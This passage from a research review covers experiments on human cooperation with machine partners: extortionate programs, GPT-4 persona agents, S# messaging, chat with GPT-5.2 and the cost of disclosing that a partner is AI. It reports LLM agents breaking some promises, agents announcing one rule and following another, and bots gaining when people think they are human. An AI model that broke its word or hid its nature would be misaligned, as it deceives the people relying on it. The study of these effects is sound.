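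Some students in the long games may also have cooperated because they expected a long relationship. Xu and colleagues told students in these games to expect more than 500 rounds. Wang and colleagues report that cooperation already differed between the long and short games in the first 60 rounds, before students could have learned anything from the extra rounds.

Students who knew they were playing a computer cooperated more often after it defected, which is consistent with weaker demands for fairness. But the instructions also told these students that the program was fixed, so they may have disliked the unequal scores just as much and given in because holding out for a better split was futile. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human who followed a fixed strategy. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some people that the program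 might revise its policy if it earned too little.

Customers of a real business have more reason to resist than these students did, because the company can change the machine. A relationship of 500 rounds is also unusually long, since a customer who visited a shop once a week would take almost ten years to reach that number.

Customers, unlike the students, can also usually leave. Wang and colleagues note that people can avoid being extorted by such a policy only if they have an option to exit. Suppose that leaving is worth 2 points a round, as in the earlier example. Someone who always cooperates with the strongly extortionate program averages only 1.91 points, so they do better to leave. With the mildly extortionate program they would average 2.54, so they do better to stay. With the usual payoffs, the highest extortion factor that would keep such a customer is 8/3, or about 2.67. At that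 factor, staying is worth the same as leaving, so a small disappointment could drive them away.

### When beating the other side earns a bonus

Becks and Milinski (2019) tested what happens when players have a reason to finish ahead (*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*). They paired 102 biology students at the University of Kiel for 49 rounds, using the same payoffs as Hilbe and colleagues but with people on both sides. In some pairs, one randomly chosen player could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than their partner. In others, either player could win it. The remaining pairs had no bonus.

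| | No bonus | One player could win the bonus | Either player could win the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Rounds in which a player cooperated | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Earnings per player per round, without the bonus | 23.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 19.0 cents |

The bonus was worth about 20 cents a round, slightly more than the average player in those pairs earned from the game. Of the 18 players who were the only one in their pair who could win it, 10 did. Becks and Milinski compared the players whose results looked most like extortion with the players in the no-bonus pairs who looked most generous. The extortioners earned less from the game than the generous players, because their partners often defected against them, and earned more only when the bonus was included.

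Their partners' resistance did not make the extortioners more cooperative. When only one player could win the bonus, extortioners reciprocated cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. Afterwards, players rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players received an average rating of 2.0 from their partners, while extortioners who alone could win the bonus received 5.1. Such reluctance to play again would matter a lot to a shop that depends on repeat customers.

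The comparison of extortioners with generous players is weaker evidence than the comparison between the three groups of pairs. Becks and Milinski assigned the bonus at random but identified the extortioners afterwards, partly by whether they had earned 10% more than their partners. They found only 19 across the two bonus groups and acknowledge that these players were not strictly extorting in Press and Dyson's sense.

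*Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) uses theory to describe "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner who wants the highest payoff can do no better than offer a fair split. This is compatible with the Kiel result, though it seems to contradict it, because players in Kiel received a bonus for being ahead, which a fair split would have forfeited. Unequal power can also protect an extortioner. Becks and Milinski cite *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* as a case in which one partner's extra power prevented the other from resisting.

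A company could accidentally create the same incentive in a machine. If the company trained or judged a negotiating agent by how much more it earned than the other side, the agent might learn to accept a smaller profit in exchange for a larger lead.

### Language-model agents told to be fair

The extortion experiments set the machine's share of the gain with four probabilities. Designers who use a language model usually describe the behaviour they want in words and let the model choose the moves. In the experiment described earlier, published in 2026 by a different team, also Wang and colleagues, students in China played against cooperative, fair and selfish agents built on GPT-4. Only the fair agents drew about as much cooperation as human partners did.

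Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, an earlier version of the paper, print the prompts. All the agents received the same rules and the same instructions to work through the payoffs before choosing. They differed only in a few sentences about their character:

- The cooperative agent was to maximise its partner's payoff as well as its own, to care about the partner's feelings, and to help rather than compete.
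- The fair agent was to maximise its own payoff while caring about fairness and valuing both sides' payoffs and feelings, but to put its own first.
- The selfish agent was to care only about its own payoff, and neither to help nor to compete.

The agents' prompts contained no instruction to cooperate, to defect, or to keep or break a promise. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10.

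The table covers the 576 students who knew whether their partners were humans or machines, 144 for each kind of partner. The other half of the 1,152 students heard only that their partners might be either.

| Partner | Students' cooperation compared with human partners | Effect in standard deviations | Promises to cooperate that the partner broke | Promises to cooperate that students broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
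| Human | – | – | 45% | 45% |
| Fair agent | 3.8 points lower | 0.11 | 10% | 57% |
| Cooperative agent | 16.9 points lower | 0.52 | 0% | 68% |
| Selfish agent | 26.5 points lower | 0.97 | 72% | 79% |

The experiment could not show that students cooperated with fair agents exactly as much as with humans, because the confidence interval runs from 13 points less cooperation with fair agents to 5 points more. Students also broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to humans, but fair agents made up for this because they more often reached agreements to cooperate than human partners did.

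The fair agents claimed only a little more than an equal share. If a student always kept their word and a fair agent broke one promise in ten, the agent would average 71 points in those rounds and the student 64. Mutual defection gives each of them 40 points, so the agent's gain over that baseline is about 1.3 times the student's. This ratio was 1.5 for the mildly extortionate program in Germany and 3 for the strongly extortionate one. These results therefore don't support having a machine take most of the gain.

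#### Why personal retaliation cannot explain the result

In the extortion experiments, people who defected faced the same program in the next round. These students knew they would meet a new partner each time, so no partner could later retaliate for a broken promise or reward a kept one.

Within a round, students earned more points by defecting, whichever kind of agent they played with, and the gain was slightly larger with fair agents. After an agreement, a student who expected the cooperative agent to keep its word gained 10 points by defecting. With a fair agent that broke one promise in ten, the average gain was 12 points, because defecting also protected the student when the agent defected. Students who cared only about points should therefore have cooperated no more with fair agents than with cooperative ones, but the actual cooperation rate was 13 percentage points higher with fair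 agents.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents drew out strong reciprocity, a willingness to cooperate with cooperative partners even when there is nothing to gain. Students could still learn over ten rounds what these agents were like, which could affect how they treated the next one. Some may also have suspected that all the agents were one program that would remember them. The researchers did not ask students in each round what they expected their partner to do, but they suggest that later experiments could ask this to help separate the possible explanations.

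#### What the researchers assigned and what they only observed

The researchers chose which persona each group of students would face, so the agents' characters did not depend on how the students behaved. But they assigned personas to whole sessions rather than to individual students. Among students who knew what their partners were, those who faced humans, cooperative agents or selfish agents played in Kunming, while those who faced fair agents played in Xi'an. The penalties for cooperative and selfish agents therefore come from comparisons within one city, but the finding that fair agents matched humans comes from comparing students in two cities. The students in one of the two Xi'an sessions also had an average age of 25, and 78% were women. In the Kunming sessions, the average age was 20 to 22 and about half the students were women.

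In the half of the experiment where students were not told what their partners were, those facing humans and those facing fair agents all played in Xi'an, and their cooperation rates differed by only 2 points. This makes it less likely that the city explains the match. The same half gives weaker support for the claim that cooperative agents do badly. Students cooperated with them 6 points less than with humans, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Students may penalise a wholly cooperative partner mainly when they are certain that it is a machine, although most of these students could tell.

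The evidence on promise-breaking is weaker still. Wang and colleagues plotted each student's cooperation against how often the agents they met had broken promises. Students cooperated more when agents broke a few promises than when they broke none, and much less when agents broke most of them. But nearly all the agents in this comparison that never broke a promise had been instructed to be cooperative or fair, and most of those that broke many were selfish. The curve therefore largely reflects differences between the personas, and it doesn't show that a machine should occasionally break its word.

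Students who defected often may also have made the agents less likely to keep their promises, because the prompts told agents to review the results of earlier rounds before choosing. The human partners don't fit the proposed pattern well, since they broke 45% of their promises, far more than the fair agents did, yet students cooperated with them at least as much. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. To find out whether occasional promise-breaking helps, researchers would have to give every agent the same persona and messages and make the agents break a randomly chosen share of their promises.

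Replacing the model behind a tested persona may change its response policy, even if the prompt stays the same. In simulations, Wang and colleagues gave the same prompts to three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fair agents usually kept their promises on every model, but those built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the most promises and those built on GPT-4o broke the fewest.

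## Telling people what the machine will do

A policy's incentives influence only people who understand them. Students who played against an extortionate program for 60 rounds would have earned the most by cooperating, but its moves gave them little sign of that. A machine that can send messages can announce what it will do, so people don't have to work out its policy from its moves, but they then have to decide whether to believe the announcement.

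If people believe a message about what the machine will do, it can change which choice they expect to earn more points. Suppose the usual payoffs apply, the continuation probability δ is 0.8, and a person thinks the machine either follows grim trigger or always defects. Against grim trigger, the person can expect 15 points from cooperating and 9 from defecting throughout. Against constant defection, they can expect 4 points if they cooperate once and then give up, and 5 if they defect from the start. Cooperating therefore risks 1 point to gain 6, and is worth trying if the person sees at least a one-in-seven chance that the machine follows grim trigger. When δ is 0.6, the possible gain and loss are both 1 point, so the person needs to see at least a one-in-two chance. When δ is 0.5, cooperating and defecting earn the same against grim trigger, so even a person who fully believes the machine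 will follow it can't expect to earn more by cooperating.

Four kinds of message can change what people expect:

- A proposal names an outcome for both sides, such as a regular order in return for a lower price. It is most useful when there are several ways to cooperate.
- A promise commits the machine in words to a cooperative move, which can reduce the fear that it will defect.
- A threat describes what the machine will do if the person defects, which can reduce the temptation to exploit it.
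- An emotional display, such as a smile or a look of regret, reacts to what has just happened and suggests which outcomes the machine is aiming for.

All four are cheap talk. A machine that planned to defect would earn more if the person cooperated, so it would have as much reason as an honest machine to promise cooperation. People can check a promise only by watching what the machine does next.

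### A program that announced its plans

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) built a program that told its partner what it intended to do. They first compared 25 existing algorithms across a wide range of two-player games. One of them, S++, ranked first or second on all six measures in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Versions of tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift did well in the prisoner's dilemma but not across the full range of games. With human partners, however, S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently in these games either.

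S++ switches between simple strategies, which the researchers call experts:

1. It works out a range of bargains that the players could reach. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, these include 3 points each, 5 for one player and 0 for the other, and alternating between two such outcomes.
2. It builds two experts from each of five bargains. One keeps to the bargain whatever happens, and the other punishes a partner who departs from it. Three more experts serve other purposes, such as limiting losses or learning from the partner's past moves.
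3. It estimates how much each expert could earn, and rules out any that fall below its aspiration level, the average payoff it treats as achievable.
4. It chooses one of the remaining experts, follows it for m rounds, and then adjusts its aspiration level.

The adjustment moves the aspiration level towards what the program has actually earned:

new aspiration = λ^m × old aspiration + (1 − λ^m) × average payoff over the last m rounds.

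The learning rate, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the aspiration level change more slowly. Suppose S++ starts with an aspiration level of 4 points a round, λ is 0.9, and the level updates after every round. If its partner resists and both sides keep defecting for 1 point each, the level falls to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97. That is below the 3 points the equal bargain is worth, so S++ will consider that bargain after four rounds. When the researchers paired two copies of S++ in Chicken, each began by trying to get the larger share and turned to fair bargains when that failed.

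The punishing experts stop once defecting has left the partner with fewer points than cooperating would have. If the bargain is 3 points each per round, a person who defects gets 5 in that round. If they keep defecting during the punishment, they get 1 point per round. After one round of punishment they have 6 points in total, the same as they would have earned by cooperating, and after two they have 7 instead of 9, so the punishment lasts two rounds. If they cooperate during the punishment, one round is enough.

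Crandall's team then added messages to S++ and called the result S#. Each expert has a fixed set of states and sends a message when its state changes. An expert that offers a bargain and punishes the other player for breaking it communicates as follows.

| What has happened | S#'s message |
|---|---|
| The expert takes over | Proposes the bargain and threatens punishment |
| The partner keeps to the bargain | Praises the partner |
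| The partner departs from it | Expresses dissatisfaction |
| The partner has gained by departing | Announces punishment |
| Punishment is under way | Expresses pleasure at the partner's losses |
| Punishment is over | Forgives the partner and returns to the bargain |

S# also uses its partner's proposals. If a proposal could meet S#'s aspiration level, S# considers only the experts whose plans match the proposal. It gives less weight to proposals from partners who do not follow them, and it stops sending messages when a partner repeatedly ignores its own proposals. It does this partly to punish the partner and partly to keep the partner from learning its plans and exploiting them.

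In the final experiment, 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a turn-taking game with S# or with one another, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. When the researchers allowed messages, both sides chose them from a fixed menu. MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker* reports that the menu had 19 phrases, including "Do as I say, or I'll punish you" and "Give me another chance". Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether people played each other or S#.

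S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, while people sent more praise, but the researchers found no significant difference in how clear or useful partners rated the two. Many people broke their word or stopped cooperating once cooperation was working, which S# rarely did. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had kept their word and kept cooperating as reliably as S# did, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# programs.

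The experiment shows that talk helped, but not which messages mattered. It also shows nothing about the machine penalty, because people did not know whether their partner was a machine.

### Why a silent machine can look like a bully

Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, studied what goes wrong when S# cannot talk. In their game, the Block Dilemma, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. Each block is worth a number of cents. Players earn the total value of their blocks if the blocks share a colour or a shape, or have nothing in common. Otherwise they lose a quarter of that total.

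The square blocks are worth the most. Players earn the most together if one takes the squares and the other the triangles, and they swap in the next round. But whoever gives up the squares first has to trust the other to give them up next time. It is safer for both to settle for medium-value sets in every round.

The researchers first studied 20 pairs of people over 15 rounds. None of the ten pairs who had to stay silent took turns with the squares. Most settled for the safer option and earned $0.67 each per round. When pairs could talk, they often took turns from the first round, and average earnings were $1.08. Pairs of S# programs often learned to take turns even without talking.

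In the next experiment, 45 people played against a robot that used S# to choose its blocks. In some games, the robot only announced its plans and what it expected from the person. In others, it showed only a "personal touch", which included facial expressions, eye movements and remarks about its feelings. In the rest, it did both or neither.

People and the silent robot cooperated in about 25% of rounds, and the rate more than doubled in each of the other conditions. Announcing plans raised people's earnings from $0.46 to $0.76 a round and the robot's from $0.76 to $1.04. Both sides gained about the same amount, so the division was no fairer and the robot stayed roughly 30 cents ahead. The robot proposed keeping the squares for itself in every round in 12 of the 22 games in which it announced plans, whereas people made that demand in only four.

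Most people suggested taking turns at some point. When the robot gave signals of either kind, 23 of the 28 people who discussed the idea with it ended up taking turns. With the silent robot, only three of eight did. When a silent partner takes the squares, its first move looks the same whether it is starting to take turns or trying to keep the squares for good. S# made this harder because its high initial aspiration level ruled out the safer option that silent pairs of people preferred.

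The machine's strategy seems to have mattered more than its appearance. In a fourth study, ten people played in silence against a human assistant who secretly followed S#'s instructions. The results resembled those with the silent robot. Fights in which both players lost money were significantly more common than between ordinary pairs of people. Overall cooperation was also lower, but with so few participants the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

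### One conversation before play

S# and the robot chose from fixed phrases, but a language model can discuss a game freely. Anwar and Georgalos tested how much this helps in *Playing Against the Machine*, a study of 234 people at two British universities. Each person played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round there was an 80% chance of another (δ = 0.8), so games lasted five rounds on average. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 points, and mutual defection paid each 17. If only one player defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. Participants received eight pence per point for one randomly chosen game.

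Three groups knew they were playing against GPT-5.2, which started each game with no memory of earlier ones. One group could not talk to it, another chatted before the first round of each game, and the third chatted before every round. A fourth group played with other people and chatted before every round.

| Share of rounds in which participants cooperated | AI, no chat | AI, one chat per game | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
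|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 48.9% | 84.1% | 84.7% | 76.3% |
| First round of each game | 57.7% | 91.5% | 88.9% | 82.8% |
| Last three games | 54.8% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 80.0% |

One conversation before play raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. The AI's opening moves hardly changed. Without chat, it already cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games, while no more than 65% of people did so in any of the seven games. The AI played much like tit-for-tat, against which a person could expect 150 points a game by always cooperating but only 105 by always defecting. Many people therefore earned less money than they could have.

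Reassurance had a good chance of working with these payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator earned only 7 points more than cooperating (greed), while cooperating against a defector earned 17 points less than defecting (fear). Cooperation was worth trying for anyone who thought the partner was at least 27% likely to follow grim trigger rather than always defect. With the payoffs used elsewhere in this report, greed is larger than fear, so a promise might have less effect.

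The AI usually made threats as well as promises, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Before play, 97.5% of its statements contained a commitment and 95.5% contained a threat to punish defection. About half described tit-for-tat. Only 21% of people's statements in these chats contained any rule for later rounds. When people chatted with one another, they wrote much less, with a median of two words, and never made threats.

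#### What strategies people seemed to follow

The researchers estimated statistically which mix of strategies best fits people's moves. The last row of the table combines win-stay-lose-shift with a strategy that punishes a defection for two rounds.

| Estimated share of participants | AI, no chat | AI, one chat per game | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
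| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other conditional strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

When people could chat before every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with AI. There is strong evidence that tit-for-tat was rarer with the AI. The evidence that unconditional cooperation was more common is weaker, since the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.062). Even with the AI, more people used one of the conditional strategies than cooperated unconditionally.

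The data also contain few defections, which makes it hard to tell people who always cooperate from people who follow tit-for-tat, since both make the same moves until their partner defects. In the two groups that chatted with the AI, 16% of rounds came after a defection by either side, compared with 28.5% when people played each other. When cooperation with the AI broke down, the person had usually defected first (in 99.6% of cases without chat, 81.5% with one chat and 95% with chat every round). Many people who seem to have cooperated unconditionally may therefore never have faced a defection by their partner.

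Tit-for-tat also fitted the AI's moves best, with an estimated share of 90% without chat, 47% with one chat and 64% with chat every round. Without chat, the AI answered almost every defection by defecting itself. It kept defecting for 2.4 rounds on average, about half the length of a typical game, and continued until the game ended in roughly six out of ten cases. People often let a defection pass, and their punishments averaged between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds. This doesn't necessarily mean the AI was unforgiving, since tit-for-tat also defects for as long as its partner does.

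#### How far to trust the comparisons

The two groups that chatted with the AI played at Lancaster, while the group without chat and the human pairs played in Birmingham. The estimated effect of chat therefore includes any difference between students at the two laboratories. Both laboratories recruited undergraduates and used the same software, and a difference between them is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points. It could more easily explain why people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with humans. That gap was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. People also had 120 seconds to chat before each round with the AI, to allow for its slower replies, but only 40 with another person.

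People who could chat did not cooperate less with the AI than with one another. The experiment can't show that chatting removed a machine penalty, because no human pairs played without chat.

One conversation may be enough only when players can see each other's moves accurately. Dvorak and Fehrler had earlier used the same payoffs with human pairs, but each signal of a partner's move was wrong one time in ten. One chat raised cooperation from 26% to 79%, and chatting before every round raised it to 90%. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that later chats helped because people had breakdowns in cooperation to repair, whereas the AI in their own experiment caused very few. The false signals may also have given people more to explain.

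### When the two sides meet only once

Promises are harder to trust when the partners will not meet again. Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025), in *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, had 192 people play a single prisoner's dilemma with a human or a language model. Half of them could communicate first, which made cooperation 88% more likely, in relative terms, with either kind of partner. Even so, cooperation remained roughly 10 to 15 percentage points lower with the language model than with a human.

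In the repeated games, by contrast, people who could talk cooperated at least as much with the AI. In a single game, neither partner can retaliate. A message can still persuade people that the machine will cooperate, but anyone who wants to exploit it then also knows that defecting is safe. The two experiments also used different models and instructions, so the number of rounds may not be the only reason for the difference.

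*When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022) used a six-round experiment to compare human and AI partners that either did or did not cooperate. When a human or AI partner proposed cooperation in the first round, 80% to 90% of people agreed, and more than 75% of people kept their promise. If the partner went on proposing cooperation and keeping its word, about 60% to 80% of people did the same in later rounds.

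The quality of a machine's messages seems to matter less. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues with agents built on GPT-4, students rated the cooperative agents' messages higher than the fair agents' on clarity, courtesy and every other quality they were asked about, but they cooperated more with the fair agents.

### Smiles and regret

A facial expression can show what a partner wants even when its moves are ambiguous. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) had 945 people in Japan and the United States play 20 rounds against a computer program that opened with a defection and then played tit-for-tat. They told some participants that the program was another person and others that it was a machine, and gave it a virtual face with one of three patterns of expression.

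The cooperative face smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the participant. The competitive face smiled after exploiting the participant and showed regret after mutual cooperation, as if it had missed a chance to take more. Both looked sad after mutual defection. The third face stayed neutral throughout.

| Expressions | Participants' cooperation when the face seemed to be from another culture | When it seemed to be from their own |
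|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.4% | 45.6% |
| Neutral | 38.6% | 37.4% |
| Competitive | 29.3% | 29.0% |

People cooperated about 16 percentage points more with the cooperative face than with the competitive one. The difference between the cooperative and neutral faces, which matters more to a designer, was only 7 or 8 points and was not statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that competitive expressions reduce cooperation than that cooperative expressions increase it.

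The same smile encouraged or discouraged cooperation depending on when it appeared. Participants could tell from an expression of regret after the opening defection that the program was not trying to exploit them, which the move alone could not show. If a machine smiled no matter what happened, people could not learn this from its expression.

When the face seemed to come from another culture, people cooperated in 41.2% of rounds with supposed humans and 34.5% with supposed machines. They did not cooperate significantly less with supposed machines when the expressions were cooperative or when the face seemed to come from their own culture.

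### When words and moves disagree

A friendly expression may do little for a partner whose moves are unfriendly. In de Melo and Terada's *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (2020), 321 Americans played 20 rounds against programs they thought were human. Each program followed either the strongly generous or the strongly extortionate policy from Hilbe and colleagues' experiment. It also showed either cooperative or competitive expressions, as in the earlier study, except that it looked angry when the participant exploited it and neutral, not sad, after mutual defection.

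People cooperated more with the generous program when its expressions were cooperative, but the extortionate program's expressions made no significant difference. People also found cooperative expressions less genuine when they came from the extortionate program. Across the whole experiment, changing the policy altered cooperation by about 31 percentage points, and changing the expressions by about 10.

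Expressions may matter more for a generous program than for an extortionate one, but this is less certain. The ordinary statistical test of that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). De Melo and Terada also report a much stronger result from a test of whether cooperation was highest with the generous program and cooperative expressions, but cooperation would be highest with that combination even if expressions had the same effect with both programs.

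People can tolerate a machine that sometimes breaks its promises. Students tolerated Wang and colleagues' fair agents, which broke about one promise in ten.

The safest way to make a machine's moves match what it says is to generate both from the same policy, as S# does. A language-model agent can state one rule and then follow another. In Anwar and Georgalos' experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly did what it had announced. When a speaker announced tit-for-tat before a game, their later moves matched it in 96% of rounds, and the speaker was nearly always the AI. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent, however, announced an end to discount codes and went back to offering them within days, which gave customers who noticed little reason to take its next announcement seriously.

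### When to state a threat

A threat can deter a defection only if the person hears it beforehand. In one of Whiting's pairs of people, the first player had been taking the squares in every round, and the second asked in a friendly way whether retaliation would be a good strategy. In the next round the second player retaliated, and neither earned anything. The first player then gave up the squares, and the two took turns for the rest of the game. Because the second player had made the threat beforehand, the first could tell what the retaliation was for and see that the threat was serious.

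Threats are not always necessary for cooperation. The people who chatted with one another in Anwar and Georgalos' experiment made none and still cooperated in 76% of rounds. Perhaps they assumed that a partner would respond to defection. People may be less sure of this with a machine, so stating the consequences would matter more. This is a conjecture, because no experiment described here compared a promise alone with a promise and a threat.

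Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants keep their promises but carry out only about half of their threats. The figure for threats comes from 108 cases in which a person or the AI made a threat after their partner had defected in the previous round. The AI made nearly all of these threats. In the chats before every round, 64% of the AI's statements contained a threat, compared with 1.6% of people's (about 14 statements). The figure for threats therefore mostly describes GPT-5.2, as do the figures of 94% to 98% for keeping conditional promises to cooperate.

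The researchers may have counted some threats as empty that were not. If an AI forgives one defection, warns that it will punish the next, and then cooperates, it has kept its word, but the researchers' measure would count this as a failure to punish.

Even a threat that a machine carries out half the time can deter defection if the temptation is small. With Anwar and Georgalos' payoffs, someone who always defected against such a machine could expect 145 points a game, 5 fewer than from cooperating. With the usual payoffs and the same δ, the limit calculated earlier means a machine can let only 17% of defections pass and still deter defection. A designer should therefore set the policy first and have the machine threaten only what it will do under that policy.

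The wording should also suit people who defect out of fear, because a bare threat could confirm their suspicion that the machine is hostile. The messages that worked for S# and GPT-5.2 usually combined a threat with an offer to cooperate, and S# also announced when the punishment was over. A shop's agent could do the same by telling a customer that it will honour the agreed discount on every order they pay for on time, withdraw it from the next order if they pay late, and restore it once they pay for that order on time.

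## Disclosing that the partner is a machine

Designers of a machine that sends messages can disclose that it is a machine or let people think it is a person. Disclosure lets people decide how far to trust their partner, and European Union law now requires it of most AI agents that deal with people directly. But people may cooperate less with a machine once they know what it is, even if its policy stays the same. Disclosure became a practical question in 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, a voice assistant that made appointments by phone and sounded human, with "ums" and "ahs". Critics called it deceitful, and some demanded that machines identify themselves before any conversation.

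### A bot that did better when people thought it was human

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) varied what a partner was separately from what people believed it was. They recruited 698 people online in the United States and Canada for a prisoner's dilemma of at least 50 rounds. About half played with another person, and the rest played with the version of S++, the program described earlier, that sends no messages. In each group, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and lied to the others.

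They reported that people cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with humans, but showed the rates for the four groups only as curves. The last column of the table is therefore an estimate. It assumes that the "bot" label lowered cooperation by ten percentage points with either kind of partner, roughly the effect they reported.

| Actual partner | What participants were told | Participants | Estimated cooperation |
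|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 170 | 46% |
| Human | Bot | 180 | 36% |
| S++ | Human | 160 | 51% |
| S++ | Bot | 188 | 41% |

When people thought S++ was human, they cooperated with it more than with human partners. Cooperation between people declined as the game went on, but people who played with S++ cooperated at a roughly constant rate, because the program rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes prolonged defection. When people knew S++ was a bot, they cooperated with it less, which cancelled this advantage. For most of the game it got less cooperation than a partner known to be human, and it matched one only late on, after cooperation between people had declined.

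Labelling the partner a human or a bot made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second, the odds that participants cooperated were about 1.6 times as high when they thought their partner was human as when they thought it was a bot, after adjusting for the partner's first move. People therefore seem to have responded less cooperatively to the same first move when they thought a bot had made it.

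S++ may have prolonged the penalty by adapting to it. Its aspiration level started at 3 points a round and fell further when people knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A program that offered cooperation for longer might have won back some of these people, but it would also have given exploiters more time to profit.

The researchers also tried to remove the penalty by telling 190 people that their partner was a bot and that the data suggested people did better by treating it as if it were human. These people cooperated no more than those who received no advice. The advice was probably sound, since participants who cooperated more with S++ also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). But it did not explain how the bot would respond to cooperation or defection, whereas GPT-5.2's announcements in Anwar and Georgalos' experiment did.

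### What the label costs in a three-way bargain

When people can choose whom to deal with, a machine may get worse terms or be left out of the deal entirely. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) measured both effects among 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a division that left the third with nothing. Each point was worth about 25p at the start and steadily lost value as the group bargained. Each group stayed together for ten rounds, one of which counted for payment.

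Every player was human, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". The researchers assigned the labels, and players did not know their own, so players labelled AI had no reason to start out bargaining differently. The table covers the groups that contained both labels.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 87.9p | 72.5p |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
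| Average earnings in those rounds | 99.6p | 87.3p |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less. They were left out of 4.7 more agreements per 100 rounds. An agreement was worth about 93p to a player on average, so exclusion cost them about 4.4p a round. When they were included, they earned 12.3p less, and players were included in about 86% of rounds, so worse terms cost them about 10.6p a round. Exclusion therefore accounts for 29% of the gap and worse terms for 71%. The two parts add up to 15.0p rather than 15.4p because this calculation weights rounds equally, while the averages in the first row weight players equally.

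Players labelled AI received worse opening offers. When players faced one opponent with each label, they offered the supposed human about 3.3 points and the supposed AI about 2.5. Players labelled AI also earned less when all three players accepted the deal, and the overall gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

The label mostly shifted money between players. Average earnings were about 80p a player in groups with at least one player labelled human, and 77p in groups where everyone was labelled AI. But players labelled human earned 88p in mixed groups, compared with 80.5p in groups where everyone was labelled human. If the same happened with a real bargaining agent, its operator would bear most of the loss from disclosure, and the people it bargained with would gain. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, lower cooperation also reduces the players' total earnings.

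Godazgar and colleagues also tested whether people treat an AI better when it represents someone. They told some groups that the AI players were independent agents, and others that a person might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was 16.0p with independent agents and 14.8p with delegates. After adjustment, the estimated reduction was 0.7p, with a 95% confidence interval from an 8.4p reduction to a 6.9p increase. A test of whether the difference was negligible narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so a modest benefit remains possible.

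This seems to conflict with von Schenk and colleagues' finding that people share more with a machine when a human receives its earnings. Their participants learned who would get the money, while these bargainers learned only who might have handed over a decision. The bargainers were also competing for the money, which may have made them less generous.

### When a language model decides for someone else

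In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had a real language model act for a real person. In their main experiment, 2,905 people in the United Kingdom played five games with no feedback between games. In some cases an early version of ChatGPT decided for the other player, who still received the earnings. Most participants made two choices in each game, one to apply if their partner decided and one to apply if ChatGPT did.

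| | Partner decided | ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other side in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Made the most common choice when both sides tried to name the same planet | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer out of 10 in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Some of these differences look like mistrust. In Stag Hunt and the planet game, nobody can profit by exploiting a cooperative partner, yet people still did less to cooperate or coordinate with ChatGPT than with a human. They also rated it less trustworthy and less cooperative. By contrast, the Americans whom Karpus and colleagues studied had expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a person. ChatGPT always cooperated in Stag Hunt, so everyone who defected against it would have earned 5 instead of 8.

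The side-by-side questions may have exaggerated the penalty by prompting people to treat the two partners differently. Participants received no feedback, so they could not correct any mistaken views of ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to repeated interactions.

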